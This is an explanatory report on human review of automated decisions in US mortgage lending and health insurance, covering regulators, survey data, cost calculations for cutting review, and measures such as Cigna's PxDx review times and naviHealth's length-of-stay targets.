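# Competitive pressure and human review in AI-assisted lending, insurance and claims decisions

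## Where people review automated decisions in lending and insurance

Lenders decide who gets a loan, and insurers decide who gets a policy and which claims to pay. Software has long done part of this work, first with fixed rules and scoring formulas and later with machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past cases. Laws, contracts and company policies often provide for a person to review the result.

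The value of a promise of human review depends on what the reviewer does. Human review means that someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome examines the individual case. In nominal review, a person signs or approves the decision without examining the case. The difference matters most for adverse decisions, meaning those that refuse an application or claim, reduce a payment, impose worse terms or end cover early.

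### A mortgage application

A borrower in the United States applies for a mortgage insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the federal agency that compensates lenders when such loans fail. The lender must underwrite the loan, which means deciding whether to offer it and on what terms. (Insurers also use "underwriting" for their decisions on policies.) A loan officer gathers the documents and enters the borrower's details into an automated underwriting system, which runs the case through FHA's scoring program, TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard, to rate the overall credit risk.

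HUD, the housing department that includes FHA, explains the program's two possible results to lenders in *TOTAL Scorecard*. "Accept" means that FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, unless its handbook requires the lender to downgrade the case to manual review. "Refer" means that an underwriter qualified under FHA's Direct Endorsement program must underwrite the loan. The lender may not accept or deny a loan solely on the automated assessment, so a person should review a referred borrower's application before any refusal.

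People still review parts of a loan that the automated system rates "Accept." FHA's *Underwriting with an Automated Underwriting System* (2015) requires the lender to verify the information behind the score and an underwriter to assess the property appraisal, but the lender generally need not analyze the credit history. In a 2016 guide, FHA told lenders that the credit documents for an accepted loan would show the scoring program's identification number instead of an individual underwriter's.

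Another review can take place after the lender has paid out the money. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, sets out such a review in its *Selling Guide*. The lender compares the data it entered in the underwriting software with the source documents. If they differ, the lender must determine whether the discrepancy is within the permitted tolerances and whether the loan is still eligible.

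### A health claim

Before a patient with private insurance has a hospital procedure, the doctor's office may ask the insurer for prior authorization, which is a decision before treatment on whether the insurer will pay. Software may read the request first. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state insurance regulators coordinate their work, describes how companies use such software. Some reported tools that pull patient details out of a medical record and match them to the request. Others reported tools that scan the record for evidence that the patient meets the clinical criteria. One company said it built its model to approve requests or pass them to a person for normal review, but not to deny them.

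A request that the software does not approve should go to a clinician, who judges whether the service is medically necessary for the patient's condition. Some refusals do not involve that judgment, such as when the plan excludes the service altogether. State rules on clinical review do not necessarily cover these administrative refusals, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

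After approving treatment, the insurer may review it again while it is under way, a step the industry calls concurrent review. Concurrent review is important in post-acute care, which follows a hospital stay and may take place in a skilled nursing facility, a rehabilitation hospital, a long-term acute care hospital or at home. A denial at this stage can end cover while the patient is still in the facility. After treatment, the hospital submits its claim, and the insurer decides whether to pay and how much. Software may settle the claim or route it to a claims examiner.

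If a health insurer denies coverage, the patient can appeal, first to the insurer and then, for private coverage, to a reviewer independent of the plan. A person reviews the case in each appeal, but only if the patient or doctor requests it.

In both mortgage and medical files, a favorable decision can pass with little human attention, and a person is likely to look only after the software has withheld approval. Two rates help describe what happens next. The override rate is the share of automated recommendations that human reviewers change. The overturn rate is the share of appealed adverse decisions that are reversed. Because the overturn rate covers only decisions that people appealed, it does not measure the error rate among all refusals.

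### Three arrangements of review

In case-by-case review, a person decides every case and the software advises, either by suggesting an answer or by only providing information. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, report that nearly half of the auto insurers in the NAIC's survey already used AI as an information resource for claims adjusters. This arrangement is the strongest in principle because every file has a reviewer, but the review becomes nominal if the reviewer simply adopts the software's suggestion. At least one health insurer monitors how long its staff take over decisions to check for undue reliance on AI tools.

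In review by exception, a person reviews only flagged cases. FHA's "Accept" and "Refer" classifications work this way, as does a prior authorization model that either approves a request or passes it to a reviewer. Auto and home insurers similarly fast-track claims with a low fraud risk. The quality of review depends heavily on the rule that selects the cases, because reviewers cannot correct a mistake in a file they never see. A milder form flags points within a file. Fannie Mae's underwriting software, for example, gives lenders "potential red flag" messages to help them find inconsistencies in an application.

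With sampling afterwards, automated decisions take effect at once and people later review a selection of them. This can expose a faulty model or careless data entry at modest cost. It helps the individual much less, because they may have gone without the loan or the treatment in the meantime. A firm that samples only closed loans will also miss every wrongful refusal, since closed loans are all approvals.

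Many firms will use more than one of these arrangements, often on the same file. A company could describe any of them as keeping "a human in the loop," so an examiner should ask which one applies to adverse decisions.

### Why firms automate approvals first

The NAIC health survey shows a wide gap between approvals and denials. Of 76 companies that sell individual major medical plans, 52 used AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, or planned or were exploring such use. Only nine gave that answer for denials. The numbers with a system already in production were 29 and four. The gap recurs in the other product lines, according to Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, the memorandum in which Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner summarized the results:

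| Product line | Companies selling it | AI for approval (use, plan or explore) | AI for denial (use, plan or explore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 76 | 52 | 9 |
| Small group | 67 | 47 | 7 |
| Large group | 66 | 45 | 5 |
| Student | 18 | 14 | 2 |

The companies reported these counts themselves, and they are approximate. When the same survey asked about whole operational areas, only 18 companies reported having AI for prior authorization in production, which is hard to reconcile with 29 in the individual line alone. The direction of the gap is still clear.

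There are several reasons to have people review refusals rather than approvals. Applicants don't appeal approvals, and fast approvals please both patients and doctors. The cost of a mistaken approval falls largely on the firm, or on whoever insures the loan, so the firm has its own motive to keep the error rate down. A mistaken refusal hurts the applicant first and affects the firm only if someone complains. Several states also let only licensed clinicians issue medical denials. In Florida, a committee amended a bill on insurance claims to make clear that a qualified person need review only denials, partial denials and reduced payments, according to the Florida House of Representatives' staff analysis *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2025).

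The pattern is weaker outside health insurance. Cole and colleagues found auto and life insurers that use or plan to use AI to automate denials as well as approvals in underwriting. This may be partly because rules about medical necessity don't apply to those decisions.

Automating only approvals can still affect people whose requests are refused. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, its software approves 700 and clinicians review the other 300. If the insurer tightens the software's criteria and it approves only 600, clinicians must review 400. With the same staff and hours, they have a quarter less time for each one, even though the software still denies no requests. Each request also reaches the clinician at a disadvantage, because the software has already declined to approve it.

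The dispute is over whether anyone examined adverse decisions. Patients have brought class actions over the use of algorithms in claim denials, arguing that insurers failed to assess their cases individually. Those suits were still pending when KFF reviewed them in May 2026.

### Who regulates what

In the United States, the regulator depends on the product. State insurance departments license insurers and examine their conduct. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private health plans a fixed sum per member to cover people eligible for Medicare. CMS rules require a health care professional to review any denial based on medical necessity. The Labor Department oversees private employers' health plans under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. ERISA exempts self-insured plans from most state insurance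 law, and most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans, according to KFF. In lending, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation share supervision of banks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes most federal consumer-credit rules, including the rule that lenders must give reasons for refusing credit. States also supervise lenders, often through a different office from the one that supervises insurers. In Florida, the Office of Insurance Regulation handles insurers, and the Office of Financial Regulation handles banks, credit unions and finance companies.

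In the European Union, national supervisors oversee insurers and most banks, and the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Data-protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they assess an individual's creditworthiness, or if they assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. High-risk systems require human oversight, and a firm's financial supervisor will normally enforce this requirement.

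### How many insurers use AI

The NAIC has surveyed four lines of insurance. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence*, a topic page last updated in April 2026, gives the headline results:

| Line | Report issued | Insurers responding | Use, plan to use or plan to explore AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | December 2022 | 193 | 88% |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% |
| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 92% |

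The health figure comparable to the other three percentages is 92%, which includes companies that were planning to use AI. The better-known figure, 84%, counts only the 78 companies that were already using it, but Cole and colleagues set it beside the other three as though it also included those with plans.

The results for the four lines of insurance are not fully comparable. The auto and home surveys left out generalized linear models, a standard statistical method, while the life and health surveys counted them as AI. An insurer using nothing more advanced could therefore have answered yes on the health survey but would have answered no on the auto survey. The samples also lean towards big companies. The health survey, for instance, went to insurers with more than $250 million in annual premiums or a significant share of a state market.

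The figures are also getting old, so current use is probably higher. The health insurers answered between November 2024 and January 2025, according to NAIC (2025), and the auto results are more than two years older. Newer information may come from examinations, since twelve states have been piloting a common set of questions about insurers' AI systems. As of August 2026, the association planned to adopt the final version of the questions at its fall meeting, according to minutes in NAIC (2026).

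Adoption figures alone do not show how often a person takes part in a decision. The closest measure is a question in the health survey about what percentage of a company's algorithms ran with no human intervention. Of 84 companies, 54 answered zero and another 21 answered 5%. At least 14 of the zeros may not reflect human review, because they came from companies that had put all their algorithms under "other", a category that some used to explain that AI made no decisions for them. The question also counted algorithms rather than decisions, and a single algorithm can decide a large share of an insurer's cases. One respondent objected to the wording for this reason, asking whether regulators meant the number of decisions or their impact.

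Regulators therefore know roughly how many insurers use AI but much less about how many adverse decisions a person has examined. They need that missing information to determine whether competition on cost leads lenders and insurers to reduce human review and, if it does, whether regulators can enforce a minimum-review rule. Such a rule would legally require a person with specified qualifications to examine specified decisions before they take effect.

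## Calculating what a firm saves by cutting review

An insurer that stops reviewing its denials saves money in two ways. It pays for fewer hours of reviewers' time, and it keeps the money for claims that a careful reviewer would have approved, unless the patient appeals and wins. The insurer's net saving is the sum of these amounts minus the expected costs of appeals, lost customers, lawsuits and penalties. Some of those costs may never arise, so each is multiplied by its probability.

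### The formula

Net gain = (N × t × w) + (E × (1 − r) × (P − S)) − (A + C + L + F)

N is the number of decisions, t is the reviewer's time saved on each, and w is the hourly cost of that time. E is the number of extra wrong denials the cut causes, and r is the share of them that appeals reverse. P is the payment the insurer would have made, and S is what it pays for substitute care. A, C, L and F are the expected costs of appeals, lost customers, lawsuits and penalties. For example, a $10 million lawsuit with a 5% chance of succeeding adds $500,000 to L.

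E should include only denials that proper review would have prevented. An insurer may refuse a claim that the policy does not cover, and it saves that money however carefully it reviews the file. The formula also has no term for harm to the patient. A patient who goes without treatment affects the result only by appealing, changing insurer, suing or prompting a regulator to act.

### Small medical claims

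ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, denied over 300,000 low-value claims in two months of 2022 through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, or 25,000 hours at an assumed five minutes each. If a reviewing doctor costs an assumed $150 an hour, the faster review costs $15,000 and the slower one costs $3.75 million. The insurer therefore saves about $3.7 million in labor in two months.

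The avoided payments depend on the size of the claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to its PxDx system. It estimated that the change would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If all of those patients won, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would stand, and at $135 each the insurer would keep about $38.5 million.

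The payment avoided on each denial is ten times the labor saving, but only wrong denials count toward the gain from cutting review. Avoided payments therefore exceed the labor saving only if more than about 10% of the standing denials were wrong.

Five minutes may be too low an estimate. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars, because staff enter the claim, a nurse screens it and a medical director reviews it. At an assumed $200 each, 300,000 denials would cost $60 million to process, while approving every claim would cost $40.5 million. An insurer with those costs would save money by paying the claims without review. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said Cigna had paid many small bills this way.

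Labor dominates the calculation for small claims because a review can cost as much as the claim itself. If the insurer had spent $200 processing each of the 17,800 nerve test denials, it would have spent $3.56 million to save $2.4 million. At a few seconds of a doctor's time each, the same denials cost almost nothing. Cutting review can therefore lead an insurer to deny claims it would otherwise have paid. The saving will then appear in its accounts as unpaid claims, although cheap processing made it possible.

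Appeals reduce the insurer's gain. If 5% of patients appeal and each appeal costs an assumed $200 to handle, the insurer spends $3 million, although some of those patients would have appealed even after a careful review. When the insurer only administers a self-insured plan, savings in reviewers' time make up a larger share of its gain, because the employer keeps the money from avoided payments.

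### Nursing-facility stays

The balance is very different for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. The rates in this example come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Of 1,000 requests for admission, insurers deny 12%, or 120. Patients and their doctors appeal 18% of those denials, or about 22, and win 95% of the appeals, so about 99 denials stand.

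Medicare paid about $16,000 per stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). At that price, the 99 stays would have cost $1.58 million. The plan usually pays for other care instead, most often at home. *Post-acute care* (2026), by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, puts the price of home care at $1,937 per 30-day period. The average course of home care lasts 49 days, so this example assumes two periods, or about $3,900. The plan then saves about $12,100 on each denial that stands, or $1.2 million on all 99.

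How much of that money belongs in the formula depends on how many of the 99 denials were wrong:

| Share of standing denials that were wrong | Wrong denials | Payments avoided | After substitute care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $158,000 | $120,000 |
| 25% | 25 | $396,000 | $300,000 |
| 50% | 50 | $792,000 | $600,000 |
| 95% | 94 | $1,505,000 | $1,140,000 |

Nobody knows which row is right. The figure in the last row is probably too high, because it assumes that unappealed denials were as weak as appealed ones, and patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal. KFF also points out that an insurer may concede an appeal to keep it from an independent reviewer, whose disagreement would hurt the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score.

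Some evidence supports the upper rows, where few denials were wrong. MedPAC reviewed payment experiments that let hospitals and groups of doctors share in any savings. The participants used less post-acute care, and quality generally held steady or improved. Some nursing-facility stays are evidently unnecessary, and a plan makes no error by refusing to pay for them.

Even in the top row, the plan saves far more from avoided payments than from labor. If a careful review takes an extra half hour of a doctor's time at $150 an hour, reviewing all 120 denials costs $9,000, which is less than the plan saves from a single wrong denial that stands.

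The price a Medicare Advantage plan pays for a nursing-facility stay is uncertain. MedPAC's average for 2024 is $20,970 per stay including the patient's share, or roughly $17,300 without it, but Medicare Advantage plans negotiate their own rates. Nursing facilities told MedPAC that the plans typically pay less than traditional Medicare, while the plans said they tend to pay the same or more. The saving also depends on what care replaces the stay. If the plan keeps the patient in hospital longer and pays the hospital a fixed sum per admission, the extra days may cost it little. But a patient who goes home too early and returns to hospital could cost the plan more than it saved.

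*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) also found that the payments at stake are larger than the paperwork costs. The study used the random assignment of some members to Medicare drug plans to measure the effects of prior authorization, and estimated that removing it would raise drug spending by $96 per member a year and save $10 in paperwork. The $96 includes justified refusals, so it measures the value of prior authorization as a whole, not the gain from doing it badly. Substitutes mattered here as well, since half of the patients affected by the restrictions switched to a related drug.

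### How one insurer did the sum

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes similar calculations in internal documents from CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. In October 2022 CVS estimated that automating as many as 174,000 approvals of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administration, or about $76 per approval. It estimated that 225,000 denials saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 per denial. The savings from denials include those that were justified, but their size shows why the company monitored denials more closely than staff costs.

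CVS tested an approval model in 2019. On a setting called "Maximize savings," the model approved a request only if the expected saving in administration exceeded the expected cost of approving something that staff would have denied. The net saving came to about $3.6 million on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests. A looser setting approved requests up to the point where the two amounts were equal. With that setting, the rate of what CVS called "Mistake" approvals rose from 1.5% to 2.1%, and the saving became a loss of more than $400,000.

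The "Mistake" rate was 5.2% for post-acute care and 0.5% for acute hospital admissions. CVS staff suggested automatically approving only 2% of post-acute requests, compared with 12.2% across the Medicare Advantage business. CVS did not start using the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities.

An insurer with expensive claims therefore has a strong reason to keep reviewers, but mainly to stop approvals. In these tests, only approvals that staff would have denied counted as mistakes. A firm that counts errors this way will see no return on the time reviewers spend finding claims that were wrongly denied.

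Insurers have also tried to estimate the cost side of the formula. In 2020 CVS made it a priority to develop a model predicting how many appeals its denials would cause, but never put the model into use. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed, with the stated aim of making the correct decision earlier. The same tool would also let an insurer carefully review only the files of people likely to appeal. The overturn rate would then fall even though decisions for everyone else had not improved. An examiner who sees a falling overturn rate should ask whether the insurer uses such predictions to allocate reviewers' time.

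The remaining costs would have to be large to change the result. In the 50% row of the nursing-facility table, the plan avoids $600,000 in payments and saves $9,000 in labor per 1,000 requests, and it spends about $11,000 on 22 appeals at an assumed $500 each. Lost customers, lawsuits and penalties would need an expected cost of nearly $600,000 per 1,000 requests to cancel these savings.

### The lender's calculation

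A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant loses the profit on a loan the applicant would have repaid. A wrong approval is worse, because the lender can lose the principal. Verbraken, Bravo and colleagues build this trade-off into a measure for choosing credit-scoring models. The measure compares the income from lending with the amount at risk and the share of that amount the lender loses in a default.

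Penn State's teaching example *Cost-Profit Consideration* assumes that a good loan earns 35% of the amount lent and a bad loan loses all of it. Lending then pays only if the chance of default is below about 26%, since 0.35 ÷ 1.35 = 0.26. A lender will therefore refuse applicants with a 30% chance of default, even though seven in ten of them would repay. Refusing those seven is a mistake in hindsight, but it is correct on the lender's figures. A reviewer can improve on these decisions only by finding information that distinguishes the applicants who would repay from those who would default.

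Suppose that software refuses 1,000 applications for $10,000 loans, and that reviewing each refusal takes half an hour at an assumed $60 an hour. The review costs $30,000. Suppose also that the reviewers reverse 100 refusals, and that the lender earns $3,500 on each loan that is repaid and loses $10,000 on each one that isn't. If 80 of those borrowers repay, the lender is $50,000 better off after paying the reviewers. If only 70 repay, it is $85,000 worse off. With these values, about 74% of the borrowers must repay for the lender to break even on the loans, and about 76% for it to cover the cost of the review as well.

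Reviewers' accuracy matters much more in this calculation than their wages. Studies of car loans show how large the gain from better selection of borrowers can be. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, estimated that credit scoring raised one lender's profit by about $1,000 per loan, far more than half an hour's review costs. In a randomized experiment, *Rise of the Machines* found that algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting, with 6.8% fewer defaults. A lender with results like these would cut human underwriting even if it paid the underwriters nothing.

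Other research favors keeping human reviewers. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2025) examined a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit where the decision relied on soft information, facts that are hard to record in a data field. Khoei (2026) argues that human underwriters protect a lender when conditions change in ways its model's training data did not cover. In car lending, the advantage of automated underwriting reversed after the COVID-19 pandemic began. A lender that estimates the value of its reviewers from calm years will therefore underestimate it.

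Lenders may also undercount the cost of wrong refusals, because they never see whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The Penn State example leaves out this lost profit by setting the cost of every refusal at zero, so in its calculation reviewing a refusal can only add to the lender's costs.

### Adding a rival

So far, each firm has made its decision alone. Now suppose that two competing insurers, A and B, each earn $10 million a year with full review. Cutting review saves a firm $4 million and adds $1 million in expected costs from appeals, lawsuits and penalties. The firm passes the $4 million on to customers through lower premiums. If its rival keeps full review, enough customers switch to move $3 million of profit from the rival to the cheaper firm. All of these amounts are assumptions.

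| Annual profit, $ million | B keeps full review | B cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps full review | A 10, B 10 | A 7, B 12 |
| A cuts review | A 12, B 7 | A 9, B 9 |

A earns more by cutting review whether B keeps full review ($12 million against $10 million) or cuts it ($9 million against $7 million). B faces the same choice, so both cut and each earns $9 million, less than the $10 million each earned when both kept full review. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

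Review could disappear even without competition. An insurer without rivals would earn $13 million if it cut review and left its premiums unchanged. It could still earn $10 million if it kept full review, whereas an insurer whose rival had already cut review would earn $7 million and have fewer customers if it did the same. A rule requiring full review would increase each competing insurer's earnings by $1 million but reduce those of the insurer without rivals by $3 million, so the firms have different reasons to support or oppose regulation.

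Customers as a group can be better off when both firms cut review. In this example they pay $8 million less in premiums, which may be worth it if review was catching few errors. But people whose valid claims the insurers refuse are worse off, and they may not have known about the risk when they chose a plan.

The pressure on a rival to follow also depends on whether the firm that cuts review lowers its price or offers more for the same price. If the firm keeps the whole saving as profit, the rival loses no customers. Medicare Advantage plans can pass savings on through the bids they submit to the government each year, because a lower bid leaves more money for the extra benefits that attract members. When CVS managers wanted $19.5 million in Medicare savings in April 2021, an employee wrote that the managers needed the savings "fast for their bid."

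In lending, competition can favor review. When one lender refuses a good applicant, a rival whose reviewers recognize that the applicant is good can profit by making the loan. This works only if the reviewers are accurate enough to pass the 74% test and fast enough to decide before the applicant borrows elsewhere.

The result for the two insurers changes if customers can see the quality of review. Suppose an insurer that cuts review alone loses customers to its rival despite its lower premium, and $3 million of profit goes with them. It now earns $6 million and its rival earns $13 million. Each insurer then earns more by keeping full review, whether its rival keeps it ($10 million against $6 million) or cuts it ($13 million against $9 million).

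Medicare Advantage members cannot easily compare how often plans deny care, because insurers do not yet have to report their denial rates for each type of service. KFF expects Medicare to require those figures from 2027, but says the data will not be available for several years. Most people who need post-acute care also need it after an unplanned emergency, when they have already chosen a plan. Star ratings give some information, but they reflect denials that an independent reviewer overturns, and most denials never reach that reviewer. Being known for careful review can also raise an insurer's costs, because it may attract people who expect to make expensive claims.

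An enforced rule that covers both firms also changes the result. In the original table, each firm gains $2 million by cutting review, whatever its rival does. An expected penalty above $2 million removes that gain, so neither firm has to worry that the other will undercut it. If the rule covers only A, B can still cut review and earn $12 million, while A earns $7 million. State review laws can create this imbalance in the market for employer coverage because most of them do not apply to self-insured plans.

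## Measuring human review in claims handling

A regulator who enforces a review requirement has to tell human review from nominal review. The denial letter is little help, because a doctor who spent half an hour on a file and a doctor who clicked past it both leave a signature. An examiner needs other records, and five measures can be drawn from them:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Where to look |
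|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | Reviewers' time divided by the cases they decided | File-access logs |
| Cases per reviewer | Cases decided in a period divided by the number of reviewers | Signature records, scorecards |
| Permitted deviation | How far staff may depart from the software's output before it counts against them | Performance goals, training documents, discipline records |
| Change in denial rate | Share of requests denied before and after automation | Decision data for each type of service |
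| Overturn rate | Appeals won divided by appeals decided | Appeals data |

Any of these can look bad for an innocent reason, and the insurer will usually offer one.

### Minutes per case

The best-known figure is the average of 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each denial under PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis." The review takes place after treatment, when the doctor's office bills Cigna with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software checks the two codes against Cigna's list of the diagnoses for which it considers each procedure medically necessary. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company, and the director signs the denial.

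Former employees told ProPublica that directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," or a fifth of a second each. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive, said the claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse."

With an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors could have reviewed only a very small share of the claims carefully. If they had spent two minutes on each of 1% of the claims, they would have reached that average without spending any time on the rest.

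The code check could miss a valid reason for a test. In 2021, a Maryland man with bone pain had a $350 blood test, which confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records contained no earlier diagnosis of the deficiency, although the deficiency could hardly have been diagnosed without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

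Cigna replied in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that 94% of the claims that go through the system are paid automatically. It said the review takes place after treatment, and that a provider in its network should not bill patients for a denied service and can resubmit the claim with a corrected code. Cigna described the software as simple sorting technology that involves no artificial intelligence, and said its medical directors do review claims whose codes don't match.

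The two sides also disagree about batch size. Cigna says each mismatched claim gets an individual review and a doctor receives no more than 50 at a time (Becker's, *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*). Patients suing the company allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that doctors denied claims in batches of hundreds or thousands. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a doctor would finish even a batch of 50 in one minute, so batch size matters less than it seems to.

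The 94% figure does not answer the complaint, which is about how doctors handled the other 6%. If the 300,000 denials that ProPublica counted were that 6%, about five million claims passed through PxDx in two months. Whether the software counts as artificial intelligence also matters little, because even a simple list can lead to review in name only if a doctor signs every denial based on it.

Cigna's best argument is that Medicare also refuses claims that lack an acceptable diagnosis code. If a wrong code is the only problem, a doctor has no medical judgment to make, and a one-second review may be long enough. But Medicare's system does not reject payment on medical grounds, according to ProPublica, whereas Cigna told the Maryland patient that his test was not medically necessary. Many states require a company doctor to review such denials. Maryland's insurance regulator said a director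 who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. An examiner should therefore read the reason in the denial letter before judging whether the review was long enough.

Short reviews are also harder to judge when software has done some of the reading. In April 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a tool called Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which directs a doctor or nurse to the important evidence in a patient's records. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, staff told the committee that the tool had cut six to ten minutes from the average review in internal testing, and that the reviewer remained responsible for verifying the evidence. The committee approved the tool.

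A reviewer who spends less time searching a long record may examine the case just as well, but there is a risk that they read only the passages the software selected. To judge the time saved, an examiner would need to know how long reviews took before, since ten minutes is a much larger cut to a twelve-minute review than to an hour-long one. It would also help to check how often reviewers opened parts of the record that the software had not highlighted.

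### Cases per reviewer

The number of cases a reviewer decides limits the average time spent on each, even if the insurer has no time logs or disputes them. ProPublica reported that one Cigna doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month. A doctor who spent all 160 working hours in a month on 60,000 claims would have 9.6 seconds for each. Spending five minutes on each would take 5,000 hours, the full working time of 31 doctors. So the conclusion that nobody studied these files does not depend on the 1.2-second average.

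A few doctors also handled much of the work. The same doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. One colleague denied more than 80,000 and another more than 63,000, each over two months. Together the three denied about 264,000 claims, which is most of the total if all the figures cover the same period. ProPublica took the numbers from an internal spreadsheet, and former Cigna doctors confirmed that the numbers represented denials. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.

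Cigna's managers also had this information. Every month they sent medical directors a scorecard showing how quickly each had cleared PxDx cases. Cigna says its directors have no incentive to deny claims, and such a scorecard does not by itself reward denials. But a company checking for nominal review could have used the same scorecard to find it.

Caseloads are a weaker measure of human review when each case takes longer. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, manages post-acute care for Medicare Advantage plans, including some run by UnitedHealth's competitors. Its care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, follow patients through their stays. They can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that the care is medically necessary, a medical director reviews the case and decides.

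UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) reports that naviHealth has about 122 medical directors and 2,000 care coordinators, of whom 1,500 work on stays already under way and 460 on prior authorization. The best evidence on a coordinator's caseload comes from Ross and Herman's (2023) investigation of naviHealth for the health news outlet STAT. One coordinator had 27 patients, and 40 during one week. A 40-hour week would leave about an hour and a half per patient with 27 patients, and one hour with 40. In that time the coordinator had to collect records, attend meetings and speak to the patient or family, and said it was impossible to do all this properly.

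The medical directors' workload is harder to estimate. If each of the 1,500 coordinators has 27 patients and a stay lasts 17 days, about 3,300 stays would end every working day. If each stay went to a medical director once, each director would have 27 cases a day and about 18 minutes for each. Directors would have less time than this because they also decide prior authorization requests, but more because many stays will end without a referral. This workload is compatible with human review, unlike the Cigna doctor's 60,000 denials. To find out whether the review takes place, an examiner would need the number of cases each director actually decides in a day.

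### Permitted deviation from the software

Permitted deviation measures how far a reviewer can depart from the software's output, which may be limited even when the reviewer has plenty of time. The dispute over permitted deviation centers on naviHealth's program nH Predict.

The program forecasts how long a patient will need care. A coordinator enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, and answers questions about physical and mental function, such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The program finds similar people in a database of six million past patients and produces a report with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date.

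The length of past nursing home stays is an imperfect guide to medical need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that some patients leave a nursing home because they can't afford to stay. A program that learns from their records will treat these early departures as normal recoveries.

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth told coordinators in 2022 to keep patients' total days within 3% of the forecast, and narrowed the target to less than 1% in 2023. The target applied to all of a coordinator's patients together, so if the program forecast 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days in total. The two years are not perfectly comparable, because the 2023 target included patients who left early to recover at home or return to hospital, while the 2022 document did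 not mention them. Including early departures makes it easier for a coordinator to meet the target when other patients need longer stays.

Even so, the allowance is small. A coordinator with 27 patients at a time, each staying 17 days, would handle about 48 patients and 816 days of care in a month. One percent of that is about eight days, so a single patient who needed nine more days than forecast would use up the whole allowance unless others left earlier than forecast.

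A coordinator could also miss this target by chance. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, and individual stays vary around them independently with a standard deviation of eight days. A coordinator's monthly total would then exceed the forecast by more than 1% in about 44% of months, and by more than 3% in about a third of months. NaviHealth said it based the 1% target on company-wide data. These chance differences mostly cancel out across thousands of patients but not across one coordinator's patients, and the company's internal presentation reported individual coordinators' results month by month.

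NaviHealth also said it used the target as one of several measures and did not apply it to individual patients' care. If a coordinator missed the target, the company said, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons. Former coordinators described much heavier pressure. They said most of their requests to extend a stay failed, and that supervisors wanted to know what the coordinator could have done to get the patient out by the forecast date.

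Patients suing UnitedHealth allege in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) that the company disciplines or fires employees who depart from the program's output. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told Ross and Herman that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. The company also faulted her for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload, so her dismissal cannot be attributed to the target alone. In one of her cases, a 78-year-old man could not yet climb the stairs at his home when his forecast discharge date arrived. A manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them sitting. Lynch herself thought Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay.

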